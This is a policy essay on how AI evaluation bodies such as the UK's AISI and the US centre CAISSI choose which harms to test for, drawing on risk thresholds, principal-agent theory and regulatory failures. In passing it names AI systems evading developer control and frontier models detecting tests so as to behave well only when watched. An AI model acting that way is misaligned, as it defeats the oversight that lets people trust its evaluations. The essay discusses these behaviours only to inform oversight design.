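Practice is divided. Researchers who quantify AI risks tend to start from a world without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario into parts and estimates each one as if nobody were using language models, drawing on historical rates, incident reports and expert advice. It then estimates how much risk the use of language models adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small business.

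AI companies often compare themselves with each other. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025 referred to the risk from competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. A company might relax its safeguards if a rival had released an equally capable model with weaker ones. This can be reasonable, because if criminals can already use the rival's model, one company's extra safeguards may protect hardly anyone. But a company seldom knows how good its rival's safeguards are, and Williams and colleagues observe that criminals can do more with two slightly different models together than with either alone. They also doubt that an aviation regulator would accept lower standards from one company because a competitor had caused more deaths.

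The larger problem is that small increases in harm can add up without ever bringing the harm into scope. Suppose ten models are released one after another and each adds £5 million to yearly fraud losses. A body that compares each model only with the one before, and takes up a harm only when the increase reaches £30 million, would never look at fraud, even though yearly losses had risen by £50 million. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this danger and finds that developers do not consistently say which kind of baseline they are using. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it to a frog that fails to notice the water heating up, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons between successive open-weight releases as a slippery slope. The forum post *Marginal risk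 is BS* treats the whole concept of marginal risk as an excuse, because it lets every developer point to the danger that others are already creating.

That goes too far, because the problem is the moving baseline. With a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, the fraud in the example comes into scope with the sixth model. The two baselines also suit different decisions. A company or regulator deciding whether to release one model has good reason to ask what that model adds to those already in use. A body deciding which harms to study over several years needs to know what effect AI as a whole is having, so a fixed baseline suits it better. But the further 2023 recedes, the more guesswork goes into estimating what fraud would look like today without AI.

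A comparison made at release can go out of date, whatever the baseline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that later fine-tuning can weaken an open model's safeguards. It also reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools, so a body that adopted marginal risk as its test would have to produce much of the evidence itself.

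The marginal risk test works worst for loss of control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that this harm has no baseline in the ordinary sense, because no AI system could escape human control in a world without AI. The baseline is therefore zero, and the marginal risk equals the total risk. But there are no historical rates from which to estimate that total, so the formula gives a precise-looking answer that depends almost entirely on a guess.

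### A severity threshold

A severity threshold brings a harm into scope if it could exceed a stated size, usually a number of deaths or a sum of money. The rationale is that people can learn from small harms through complaints, court cases, product repairs and accumulated statistics, but an engineered pandemic leaves no such opportunity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, says that companies' frameworks typically focus on a narrow set of severe and irreversible risks. A number is also harder to interpret broadly than an adjective such as "serious".

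The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with the number H.R. 9925, contains an unusually exact threshold. The bill would place duties on developers and does not set the scope of CAISSI's tests, but its definition of "catastrophic risk" shows what a severity test does to a list of harms. The definition has several conditions, and a risk must meet all of them:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
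- A developer's work with a frontier model, or someone's use of it, would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
- All this harm comes from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model does one of the things on a short list.

The list has three routes. The model may help someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, where that help is not publicly available. It may, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user.

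The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the threshold for human victims as "50+", but under the bill's wording an incident with exactly 50 victims does not meet it.

The single-incident condition matters more than the exact number. If an unsupervised AI agent attacks a hospital's computers and 60 patients die, a foreseeable risk of that event can count as catastrophic. If 600 people kill themselves over a year after chatbots encourage them in separate conversations, ten times as many people die, but no single incident comes near the threshold. Encouraging suicide also doesn't obviously fit any of the listed routes, but the deaths would be excluded even if it did. Cyberattacks are a listed route, yet if 200 separate attacks each killed three people, those 600 deaths would still not count.

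The bill does not define "incident" separately, so a lawyer might argue that a single faulty update to a chatbot was the incident and that all such deaths arose from it. That argument would be harder to make about a weakness that many models share. Most fraud falls outside the bill for a similar reason. The bill lists theft by false pretences, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and a scam that takes £5,000 from each victim would need an enormous number of victims in one incident to qualify.

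The bill also names three exclusions. A risk does not count if it comes from:

- information that people can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data);
- lawful activity of the federal government;
- harm done by the model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute.

The exclusion for public information is a marginal-risk test within a severity test. Its baseline is close to a world without AI, so a developer could not rely on it by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same recipe. The weapons route is worded more loosely. It covers help that is "not publicly available" without specifying where else the help might come from, so a developer could argue that anything an open-weight model provides is publicly available. If that argument succeeded, older models would become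 the baseline, and the definition would no longer cover the danger once a single open-weight model could provide the same help.

The bill uses this threshold for only some of its provisions. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, developers would have to report several kinds of incident in which nobody was hurt, such as a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control. But under the bill's strongest power, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model only after finding that a catastrophic risk was imminent. This division seems sensible, because a high threshold protects companies from drastic orders issued on weak grounds. An evaluation body cannot issue such orders, so companies need less protection from it, and it has more reason to look at harms that are still small or that affect one victim at a time.

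The definition set out here comes from the bill's July 2026 text and may well change, because the bill is not law. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July with support from both parties, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the six sponsors, wanted a committee session in September to amend the bill and wanted to add wording on keeping models contained. Faisal (2026), in *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, reported that the two lead sponsors had published a revised outline by late November, but that Congress had not agreed on any AI bill.

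### A list of subjects

The simplest test is whether the harm appears on a list. If cyberattacks are on the list, the body tests for them. With a list, a director knows whom to hire, companies know which tests to expect, and work can begin without anyone having to estimate expected harm.

Existing lists of harms are very similar. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most companies' safety frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities, and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority also cover subjects such as unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation, and several companies added harmful manipulation and other subjects in 2025. The similarity makes it easier for governments to share tests, but it is weak evidence that the lists cover the right harms, because the drafters of each list can read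 the others.

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for an American federal framework, for example, lists cyber threats, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a review for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) observes that the list omits privacy, discrimination, fraud, job losses and harm to consumers. Khan considers the choice defensible because the list covers the catastrophes, but also convenient for OpenAI because the omitted harms account for most existing AI regulation and its costs. She adds that two of the four listed subjects, loss of control and self-improvement, have no accepted measurement.

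The breadth of each entry matters. Kapoor and colleagues complained that people who discuss "cybersecurity" often lump together threats, such as writing malware and finding software weaknesses, that can carry quite different risks. A body could truthfully report that it had covered cyber threats after testing for only one of these.

Lists work least well for harms that belong to no established speciality. For example, AISI now studies the market instability that many AI agents could cause together. This could happen without an attack or a crime, so an official listing weapons and crimes would have no obvious heading for it. One remedy is a catch-all clause like the EU's.

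### Comparative advantage

A government could also reserve its evaluation body for tests that nobody else can run, which AISI already treats as one reason to take up a subject. For example, a university cannot check a model's answers against classified knowledge of nuclear weapons. The argument for this test is value for money, since a government team would add little by repeating work a university can do, such as measuring whether a public chatbot gives different career advice to women and men.

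OpenAI's proposal lists the US government's special assets, such as classified intelligence, expertise in defending against cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and secure computers. Khan accepts that these assets are real but doubts that testers can use them yet. Agencies would need security clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not exist in usable form, and the government would still lack the companies' models, methods and specialists. A body that claims a comparative advantage should therefore be able to show that its own testers have the classified knowledge, not just that it exists somewhere in government.

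The test of whether government is best placed to assess a harm also gives different answers depending on which of government's advantages counts. The scope is narrow if the advantage is secret knowledge, which helps mainly with weapons, cyberattacks and hostile states. Access to unreleased models would justify a wider scope, since testers can use that access to look for bias or bad medical advice as easily as for weapons risks. A mandate that says only "harms that government is best placed to test" leaves this choice to the body's director.

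Fraud passes the test only because of the expert knowledge AISI can draw on. Anyone could download the models that gave the most useful answers in its fraud study, but most academic teams would struggle to recruit the serving law-enforcement experts who helped with it.

Comparative advantage is a poor test for harms that others could measure but don't. Discrimination by hiring software is a likely example. Researchers can test the software if they can get access to it, but employers hold the records of who applied and who was hired, and may not want to share them. A government body might then leave the subject to outsiders who lack the money or data to study it. Before dropping a subject because others could cover it, a body should name an organisation that is already testing for the harm.

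### Any serious harm to people or rights

The widest test covers every serious harm that AI does to people or their rights, as the UK's 2023 definition nearly did. The argument for this test is that the victim's loss is the same whether or not the capability is new. It also covers harms that the single-incident rule excludes, because 600 deaths are serious even if they are spread across many incidents.

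"Serious" can mean serious for each victim or serious in total, and a mandate should specify which. *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (Murray, Schuett and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where this distinction matters. If many employers use the same biased model, it can put members of the same group at a disadvantage in every job application they make. A single rejection may be a minor injury, but rejection by every employer can shut a person out of work.

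Their comments also show how a wide list grows. NIST's draft named 12 risks of generative AI. Murray and colleagues, who work on AI governance, proposed six more:

- job losses from automation;
- persuasion and deception;
- accidents;
- collective failures such as the hiring case;
- loss of control;
- interference in elections.

Each addition is reasonable. In the same document they noted that NIST's draft already marked several hundred recommended actions as "foundational", and asked NIST to separate core actions from the rest. With a wide test, an evaluation body still has to choose among harms, but the choice moves from the mandate to the annual work plan, where fewer people will notice it.

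Murray and colleagues suggest ways to limit such a list without naming subject areas. Its drafters can specify the type and level of harm, the period and region in which it might occur, and whether indirect effects count. For example, a government could tell its evaluation body to cover any serious injury or loss of rights that a model might directly cause within two years. That would include hiring discrimination and self-harm but leave out slow changes in the labour market.

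Under the widest test, which lets a body study any harm, the harms most likely to be neglected are catastrophes that have not happened yet. The body will hear from people whom AI has already hurt and from the politicians who represent them, but not from the victims of a future pandemic. Unless the mandate reserves staff for such dangers, testers may find it hard to justify years of work on them.

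### Using several tests together

Actual mandates combine these tests, and how they combine them matters as much as which tests they use. The EU's definition of systemic risk joins its conditions with "and", so a harm that fails any one of them is out of scope. A mandate built this way misses every harm that any of its conditions wrongly excludes.

An evaluation body could instead count a harm as in scope if it passes any one of the tests. Loss of control would then qualify because of its severity, even though nobody can calculate its marginal risk. Fraud would qualify because of its marginal risk, even though no single scam is a catastrophe. The drawback is a long list, since nearly every harm passes some test.

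AISI weighs its three considerations against each other, so a harm that is strong on two and weak on the third can still be in scope. This weighing also makes its choices hard for outsiders to predict or dispute, because officials can justify almost any decision by changing the weights. A body could remove much of this difficulty with little effort by publishing its reasons for accepting or declining each subject.

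### What "demonstrable" requires

None of these tests specifies how much evidence a harm needs before anyone applies the test to it. CAISSI's mandate sets this threshold with the word "demonstrable". Read strictly, that word requires somebody to show a risk before the centre tests for it. But testing is the usual way to show what a model can do, so a harm that nobody has tested for stays undemonstrated, and the centre still has no reason to test for it.

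Evidence of a harm can also come from outside the evaluation body, through universities, companies' own tests, criminal cases or accidents. But a body that waits for such evidence will often learn of a danger late, and in some fields the evidence may never arrive. Only a government can safely test a model against classified knowledge of weapons, so outsiders cannot demonstrate that risk. The strict reading therefore does the most damage where the case for a government body is strongest. It also works badly for loss of control and self-improvement, which have no accepted measurements, so someone has to start work on them before anyone can demonstrate the risk.

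Even a completed test may miss a real danger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that frontier models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use. If a model behaves well because it has detected the test, the result is very weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

Without some requirement of evidence, a mandate has no limit. Anyone can imagine a way for AI to cause a disaster, and a body with a few dozen specialists cannot investigate every suggestion. Ministers and officials could also use speculation to justify studying whatever they already wanted to study. If evidence is required, people who propose a new subject must at least say what they think will happen and how one could tell.

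The reply justifies asking for evidence, but not for proof that the harm is already possible. The FRONTIER Act uses a lower standard, "foreseeable and material", which lets people argue from a plausible mechanism before anything has gone wrong. An evaluation body could go further and ask for stronger evidence before running more expensive tests, matching the tiers AISI already uses for its tests. A written risk model could be enough to justify an automated test. A worrying result, or a good reason to distrust a reassuring one, would then justify slower and more expensive tests. CAISSI could do the same under its current wording if it publicly adopted the looser reading of "demonstrable".

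## Does a wide mandate weaken an agency's main work?

The usual argument for a short list of harms is that every extra duty detracts from the main one, partly because a tester can't do two jobs at once. A stronger version is that extra duties also change what staff try hardest at, so an agency with twice the duties and twice the money could still do its original job worse. Economists have modelled this effect and political scientists have looked for it in real agencies, but their findings only partly support a narrow mandate.

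### How a measured task crowds out an unmeasured one

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, began with a dispute about schools. Supporters of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to drill the basic skills that the tests covered. Holmstrom and Milgrom built a model that shows when the opponents are right. With two tasks, it works like this:

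1. A worker divides effort between the tasks, giving t₁ to the first and t₂ to the second. The employer receives the benefit, B(t₁, t₂), but can't see the effort itself.
2. For each task the employer sees a result, which is the effort plus a random error. The variance of the error, σ₁² or σ₂², expresses how hard the task is to measure.
3. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a₁ for each unit of the first result and a₂ for each unit of the second.
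4. The work costs the worker C(t₁ + t₂), which depends only on total effort. The worker also dislikes having pay depend on luck, to a degree r.
5. The employer sets a₁ and a₂ to make B − C − ½r(a₁²σ₁² + a₂²σ₂²) as large as possible, knowing that the worker will then choose whatever effort suits the worker best.

Suppose nobody can measure the second task at all, so that σ₂² is infinite. Any reward for it would depend only on luck, so the employer has to set a₂ at zero. But a worker who is rewarded only for the first task will put no effort into the second. The employer can protect the second task only by setting a₁ at zero too and paying a fixed wage. The fixed wage works because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. They prove the result for a builder whose punctuality is easy to measure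 but whose care and courtesy are not. If the job is worthless without some care, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time.

The same thing could happen at an evaluation body. A hypothetical team willingly does ten units of work a month. It can run automated cyber tests, which its minister can count, or study how a model might escape human control, which may produce nothing to show after a month of good work. The values below are invented. In the first case, each task is worthless without the other, so the value is the effort on one multiplied by the effort on the other. In the second case, each task is useful alone, with diminishing returns, so the value is the sum of the square roots of the two efforts.

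| Effort on cyber tests | Effort on loss of control | Value if each task needs the other | Value if each is useful alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

If the minister asks for an even split, the team has no reason to refuse. If the minister rewards the number of cyber tests, the team shifts all its effort to those tests and perhaps works a little harder, as in the last row. This shift makes the result worse in both cases. Even where each task is useful alone, the team would have to double its effort, to twenty units, to match the even split.

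Although ministers do not pay testers by the test, they reward work through budgets, promotions and public praise. The model therefore suggests that the effect of an added duty depends on whether it is easier to measure than the main work. If the main work is easy to measure and the added duty is not, the main work is safe but the added duty suffers. An evaluation body's most important work is often the harder to measure, because it involves warning of disasters that may never happen. Added duties are most likely to damage that work when their results are visible, as with helping companies write standards or counting how many civil servants use AI. Work on another catastrophic risk would compete for staff, but it would be about as hard to measure as work on the first.

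Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, and should reward them differently. For an evaluation body, this would mean separate teams, with the loss-of-control team exempt from any target for the number of tests it finishes. Their model assumes, though, that the work divides cleanly and that neither team gains from doing both kinds.

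They also explained why an employer might forbid an activity outright. Many offices ban personal phone calls because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of, say, 2% of working hours. Such bans are most useful where the main job is hard to measure, since the employer can't use rewards to draw people back to it. Leaving a harm out of an agency's mandate could likewise keep staff on its main work, though the parallel is loose because the banned activities in the model benefit only the worker. In the model, an employer may ban an activity that is more valuable than a permitted one because people would spend too long on it. A minister could likewise leave discrimination out of a mandate without thinking it matters less than fraud.

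### Reputation, and the neglect of secondary goals

Most officials earn the same salary whether their agency does well or badly. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) therefore studies a different motive, the wish to look able to superiors and future employers. If an official has one clear job, outsiders will read a good result as a sign of talent, which makes effort worthwhile. Having several missions weakens this motive, especially when the missions are "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is pursuing. For example, a thin report on bias could mean that the team was poor or that it had spent the year working on cyberattacks.

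Dewatripont and colleagues also conclude that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy, and that specialised officials have stronger incentives. Both findings probably matter a great deal to evaluation bodies, which recruit people who could earn more at an AI company and who care what other researchers think of them. But these findings don't necessarily favour a short list of harms, since a long list with a published work plan could be clearer to outsiders than a short one built around the word "demonstrable". CAISSI may also have weakened its staff's motivation more when it stopped publishing its research than it would have by adding a subject, because outsiders can't credit people for work they never see.

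In *Too Many Things to Do*, Biber (2009) applies the multitask model to US federal agencies and predicts that an agency will neglect a secondary goal if that goal is hard to measure and interferes with the main one. Such conflicts are common. The National Park Service must protect Yosemite from air pollution and let millions of visitors drive there, and the Food and Drug Administration must approve new drugs quickly and make sure they are safe. Biber's main case is the US Forest Service, which critics have accused of putting timber ahead of its other purposes, such as wildlife and recreation.

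Even an agency that acts in good faith, has not been captured by industry and fully shares Congress's aims will do more of what Congress can see, because Congress rewards and punishes it through hearings, budgets and changes to its jurisdiction. Better measures of the neglected goal could solve the problem. Biber doubts that many agencies will find them, since an agency's history and its staff's professional training usually favour the main goal, and some goals are too subjective to measure.

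Biber's theory predicts that if AISI added discrimination to its mandate, its security work would continue much as before and its discrimination work would be poor, particularly the part that involves finding out what happens to real job applicants. The government would then have a body officially responsible for discrimination but little useful evidence about it. This reason to hesitate differs from the common objection that the new subject would weaken the security work. The small share of human-influence work in AISI's 2026 output fits Biber's theory, but it is weak evidence because ministers may want that balance.

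A wide mandate can also make it harder to hold an agency to account. In *Socially Responsible Agencies*, Tirole (2023) warns of this for competition authorities that pursue wider social aims and central banks that pursue green ones. An evaluation body that missed a biological risk could likewise point to its good work on fraud, and Parliament would have no agreed way to weigh one against the other.

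### Carrigan's comparison of 144 agencies

These theories predict that agencies with mixed duties will perform worse. Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail?*, a Harvard thesis that became a book in 2017, tested this prediction on 144 US federal agencies. President George W. Bush's budget office had graded almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. Carrigan scored each agency using only the part of its programmes' grades that measured results, on a scale from 0 to 100, and gave more weight to larger programmes. Carrigan classed an agency as a "multiple-purpose regulator" if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another kind, such as making grants or providing a service.

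| Type of agency | Number | Average score for results | Staff who strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not regulate | 95 | 56.2 | 32.3% |
| Only regulates | 11 | 63.3 | 31.9% |
| Regulates and does other work | 38 | 47.9 | 29.1% |

The 38 mixed agencies scored nine points below the other 106, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 2% of the time. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for each agency's funding and political leaning. The size of an agency's budget made no detectable difference to its score. Money may still matter, because even a large budget can be too small for an agency's duties.

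Mixed agencies did about equally badly on their regulatory programmes, which scored 49.0, and their other programmes, which scored 48.2. These scores don't support the popular account of regulatory failure, in which an agency abandons regulation for its other work. Carrigan also looked separately at agencies that combined one of six other kinds of programme, such as grants, loans or research, with something else. In five of the six cases, these agencies did not do significantly worse than others.

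The staff survey suggests that the gap arose partly because people in mixed agencies were less sure what their work was for. Carrigan argues in *Structured to Fail?* that this explains only part of the gap. The rest arises because agencies usually try to reduce the confusion by putting their missions in separate offices, each with its own managers and computer systems, and those offices then stop sharing what they know.

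This is also why Carrigan doubts that breaking up an agency always helps. Two goals can conflict while the daily tasks behind them support each other. In 2010, for example, Ben Bernanke and Paul Volcker told Congress that supervising banks gave the Federal Reserve information it needed to set monetary policy. Critics replied that the Fed might go easy on weak banks to hide its own policy mistakes. Both could be right, and a split would remove both the conflict and the shared information. Carrigan describes a cycle in which politicians merge agencies to improve coordination, divide them after a scandal, and later merge them again. In *Structuring Regulators*, Carrigan and Poole (2015) reviewed broader research and found the same trade-off, adding that good management can reduce the damage from either choice.

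An evaluation body's work on one harm can help it test for others. A team that learns to break a model's safeguards can use that skill in tests for both weapons and fraud, and one agreement with a developer covers access for both. Less of this work carries over to hiring discrimination, because much of the evidence is in employers' records.

Carrigan's figures should be applied to AI with caution. Only 11 of the agencies were purely regulators. The graders worked for a Republican White House, and agencies with a conservative reputation received noticeably better marks. Politicians may also give mixed duties to agencies that already have harder problems, in which case the mixture would not be the cause of the low scores. The most important limitation is that Carrigan compared agencies by their functions. A body that tests AI for fraud risks as well as biological weapons risks has a wider scope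 but still has one function, testing, so the figures provide little evidence of how a longer list of harms would affect its work.

They are more relevant to CAISSI, which tests American companies' models and also opposes burdensome foreign regulation. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* reports that staff are generally less certain of their purpose in agencies that must both support and restrain the same people or organisations. On this evidence, CAISSI's duty to help the industry is a greater risk to it than adding a fourth or fifth harm to its mandate would be.

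### The Minerals Management Service

Carrigan's main case study is the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the US Department of the Interior created in 1982. MMS leased areas of seabed to oil companies, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated the safety of their drilling. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP was leasing, killed 11 workers and started a spill of several million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, announced that the department would split up MMS's "three distinct and conflicting missions". A new office took over revenue in October 2010, and a year later separate bureaus took over leasing and safety.

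In January 2011, the presidential commission on the spill traced the blowout to management failures at BP, Halliburton and Transocean. It also criticised MMS for having had a financial incentive to promote drilling since its creation, and for lacking the resources, training and engineering experience to oversee deepwater wells. An Interior Department safety board had already reported that the Pacific region had 5 inspectors for 23 production facilities, while the Gulf had 55 for about 3,000.

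Carrigan's history suggests that the revenue mission was probably not to blame, even though more drilling meant more money for the government. When the department set up MMS, many people believed that revenue collection had suffered from being too close to regulation, so the founders kept the two apart. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's review of Carrigan's book, the lack of coordination did the most damage to revenue collection.

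The leasing mission is a more likely cause. Leasing and safety staff worked closely together, and for the agency's last fifteen years politicians and the public pressed for more offshore production. Congress passed a law in 1995 reducing royalties on deepwater oil. According to a Cato Institute review, revenues then kept rising, and Congress and the industry were satisfied until 2010.

So the failure came more from a conflict between two particular goals than from the number of goals. Under-resourcing also contributed, and it was connected to that conflict, because the Congress that wanted more drilling also decided how many inspectors to fund. A separate safety agency would have depended on the same Congress for funding. Even after the split, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2016 that restructuring at the new safety bureau had not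 fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

### The Financial Services Authority

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had a much wider mandate. From December 2001 it regulated almost all of the UK's financial industry, from global banks to small firms of financial advisers. Parliament had given it four objectives: maintaining confidence in the financial system, raising public awareness of it, protecting consumers and reducing financial crime. The FSA had to judge both whether firms were likely to stay solvent (prudential regulation) and whether they treated customers fairly (conduct regulation).

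Northern Rock was a mortgage bank that got most of its funding from financial markets and less than a quarter from savers. In August 2007 those markets stopped lending to it. On 13 September news broke that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency support, and the next day savers queued outside its branches to withdraw their money. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

*The run on the Rock*, published that January by the House of Commons Treasury Committee, concluded that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty as a regulator. In March, the FSA's internal auditors reported that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough about the weakness of its business model, that senior staff had not checked the supervisors' work, and that the FSA had assigned too few people to the bank. At times, departments that dealt mainly with insurance companies had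 been responsible for Northern Rock.

Breadth played some part in this. A regulator that covered only banks could not have assigned a bank to a department of insurance specialists. The *Turner Review*, which the FSA's chairman published in March 2009, also accepted that, with hindsight, the FSA had focused too much on conduct regulation. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this. Customers often complain about unfair treatment, and a regulator can count the complaints it resolves, but a bank's weakness may stay hidden until the bank fails.

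The same review gave other causes unrelated to breadth. The FSA had believed that markets largely correct themselves and that a bank's own managers were the best judges of its strategy. Its 2011 report on the collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland added that politicians had long pressed the agency to regulate with a "light touch". A specialised bank regulator of that period would probably have held the same beliefs and faced the same pressure. The FSA's goals also conflicted less obviously than those of MMS, since solvent banks are good for consumers too.

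The FSA charged fees to the firms it regulated and employed more than 2,000 people, so the FSA's shortage of supervisors for Northern Rock came mainly from its managers' choices rather than a lack of money overall. A large budget doesn't protect an agency's main work if managers can move staff away from it during quiet years.

On 1 April 2013 the government replaced the FSA with two regulators. The Prudential Regulation Authority, under the Bank of England, took over supervising the solvency of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority took over supervising how firms treat customers. This kind of split can keep specialists working on solvency in quiet years, but it does not rule out failure. The Netherlands had divided its regulators along similar lines in 2002, and its government still had to rescue large banks in 2008.

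### CAISSI's duties and its money

Under-resourcing is easier to establish at CAISI than in either of these histories. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that wants the centre to grow, puts the total at about $15 million by adding the year's share of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimated that a centre limited to basic evaluations and baseline standards would need $26 million a year, and that one carrying out every duty the administration had assigned would need up to $84 million.

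Staff account for most of the cost. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people and leave nothing for computing. Its estimate for the full set of duties divides as follows:

| Work | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
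| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million |
| Computing, contracts, support staff and other costs | About $32 million |

CAISSI has one of the shortest lists of harms of any evaluation body, yet its work would still take several times its budget because it has many tasks besides testing for dangerous capabilities. A government that wants a focused body has to limit its tasks as well as the harms it covers. IFP's limited centre would keep the core tests for dangerous capabilities and drop many of the secondary duties.

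Congress has recognised the gap between the centre's responsibilities and its funding but has not closed it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had unanimously approved a bill to give the centre a basis in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, although Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending laws. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, called that amount "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew that proposal too. The amount the committee approved was less than the $27 million the White House had requested for fiscal 2027.

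As long as the centre has too little money for all its duties, its managers have to choose which ones to neglect. Biber's theory suggests that they will neglect those whose results are hardest to show. CAISI could, for example, make slow progress on better tests for backdoors in foreign models, which IFP describes as an open research problem, but keep comparing American and Chinese systems because the comparisons produce a clear ranking. A short list of harms would not prevent this.

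### AISI's staff and the proposal on assurance

AISI has had more resources than CAISI to widen its work. ABC News put CAISI's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies that AISI gets roughly $80 million a year. That is close to what IFP estimates an American centre would need to perform all its duties. AISI also had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. There is no public sign that its newer subjects, such as fraud and persuasion, have weakened its cyber and weapons work, but outsiders would struggle to tell because AISI keeps much of that work confidential.

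Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, want AISI to take on a different kind of task. They propose that it support Britain's assurance industry, the private firms that check whether AI systems are fit to use. They argue that AISI should offer more than pre-release tests because its access to unreleased models is weak. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and access returned only after 17 days.

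Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI develop Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, into a standard tool for the industry. AISI would also help set the requirements that firms must meet before they can check AI systems used in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which already approves testing bodies in other fields, could then certify those firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this work goes beyond AISI's present remit as a security research body and would need a deliberate political decision. They also warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. They think AISI should avoid becoming a research funder or leading the use of AI in public services.

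The first part of the plan would probably do little harm to AISI's main work. Its own testers use Inspect every day, so improvements made for outside firms would help them too, much as bank supervision helps the Federal Reserve with monetary policy. Writing requirements for government buyers, however, would take experienced testers away from testing. It would also produce results that a minister can easily count at budget time, such as the number of certified firms, while loss-of-control research produces nothing similar.

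The plan would also give AISI an interest in the growth of an industry whose methods it should be free to criticise. Leaving certification to the UK Accreditation Service reduces this conflict, but AISI would still judge the quality of evaluations by firms it was supposed to help succeed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect that a shift away from pre-release testing would free some staff for the new work. Unless ministers hired more testers first, AISI would then be moving staff to assurance from the work that governments created it to do.

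## Which harms does a narrow mandate miss?

A short list of harms gives testers a clear job, but people may still suffer from whatever the list leaves out. A harm can escape a capability-linked mandate in four ways:

- It comes from older or weaker models, like the downloadable ones that gave the most useful answers in AISI's fraud tests.
- It consists of many separate injuries, none of them large enough to look like a national danger. The FRONTIER Act's single-incident rule would exclude such harms however many people they affected.
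- It comes from how people deploy a system. A model can pass a laboratory test and still do damage once a company markets it to children or leaves it running unsupervised.
- It comes from a capability that the mandate's drafters did not list.

A government can bring older models or a missing capability into scope by rewriting the mandate. Harms from deployment are harder to cover, because testers have fewer methods for them. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviews 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 papers. About 57% of the measures assessed the model, 43% its output, and only 25% how users interact with that output (some measures counted in more than one group). Among measures of fairness, 87.5% assessed the model or its output. An evaluation body told to cover discrimination could therefore borrow plenty of tests of a model's answers but few that show who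 was turned down for a job. The review leaves out methods published after early 2024.

Older agencies have missed harms for similar reasons. In the cases of Elixir Sulfanilamide and horsepox, the law left a gap. The US disaster agency and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority had powers they could have used, but they were focused on other things. Because all four cases are failures, they can show how a gap does damage but not how often a narrow mandate works well.

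### Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937

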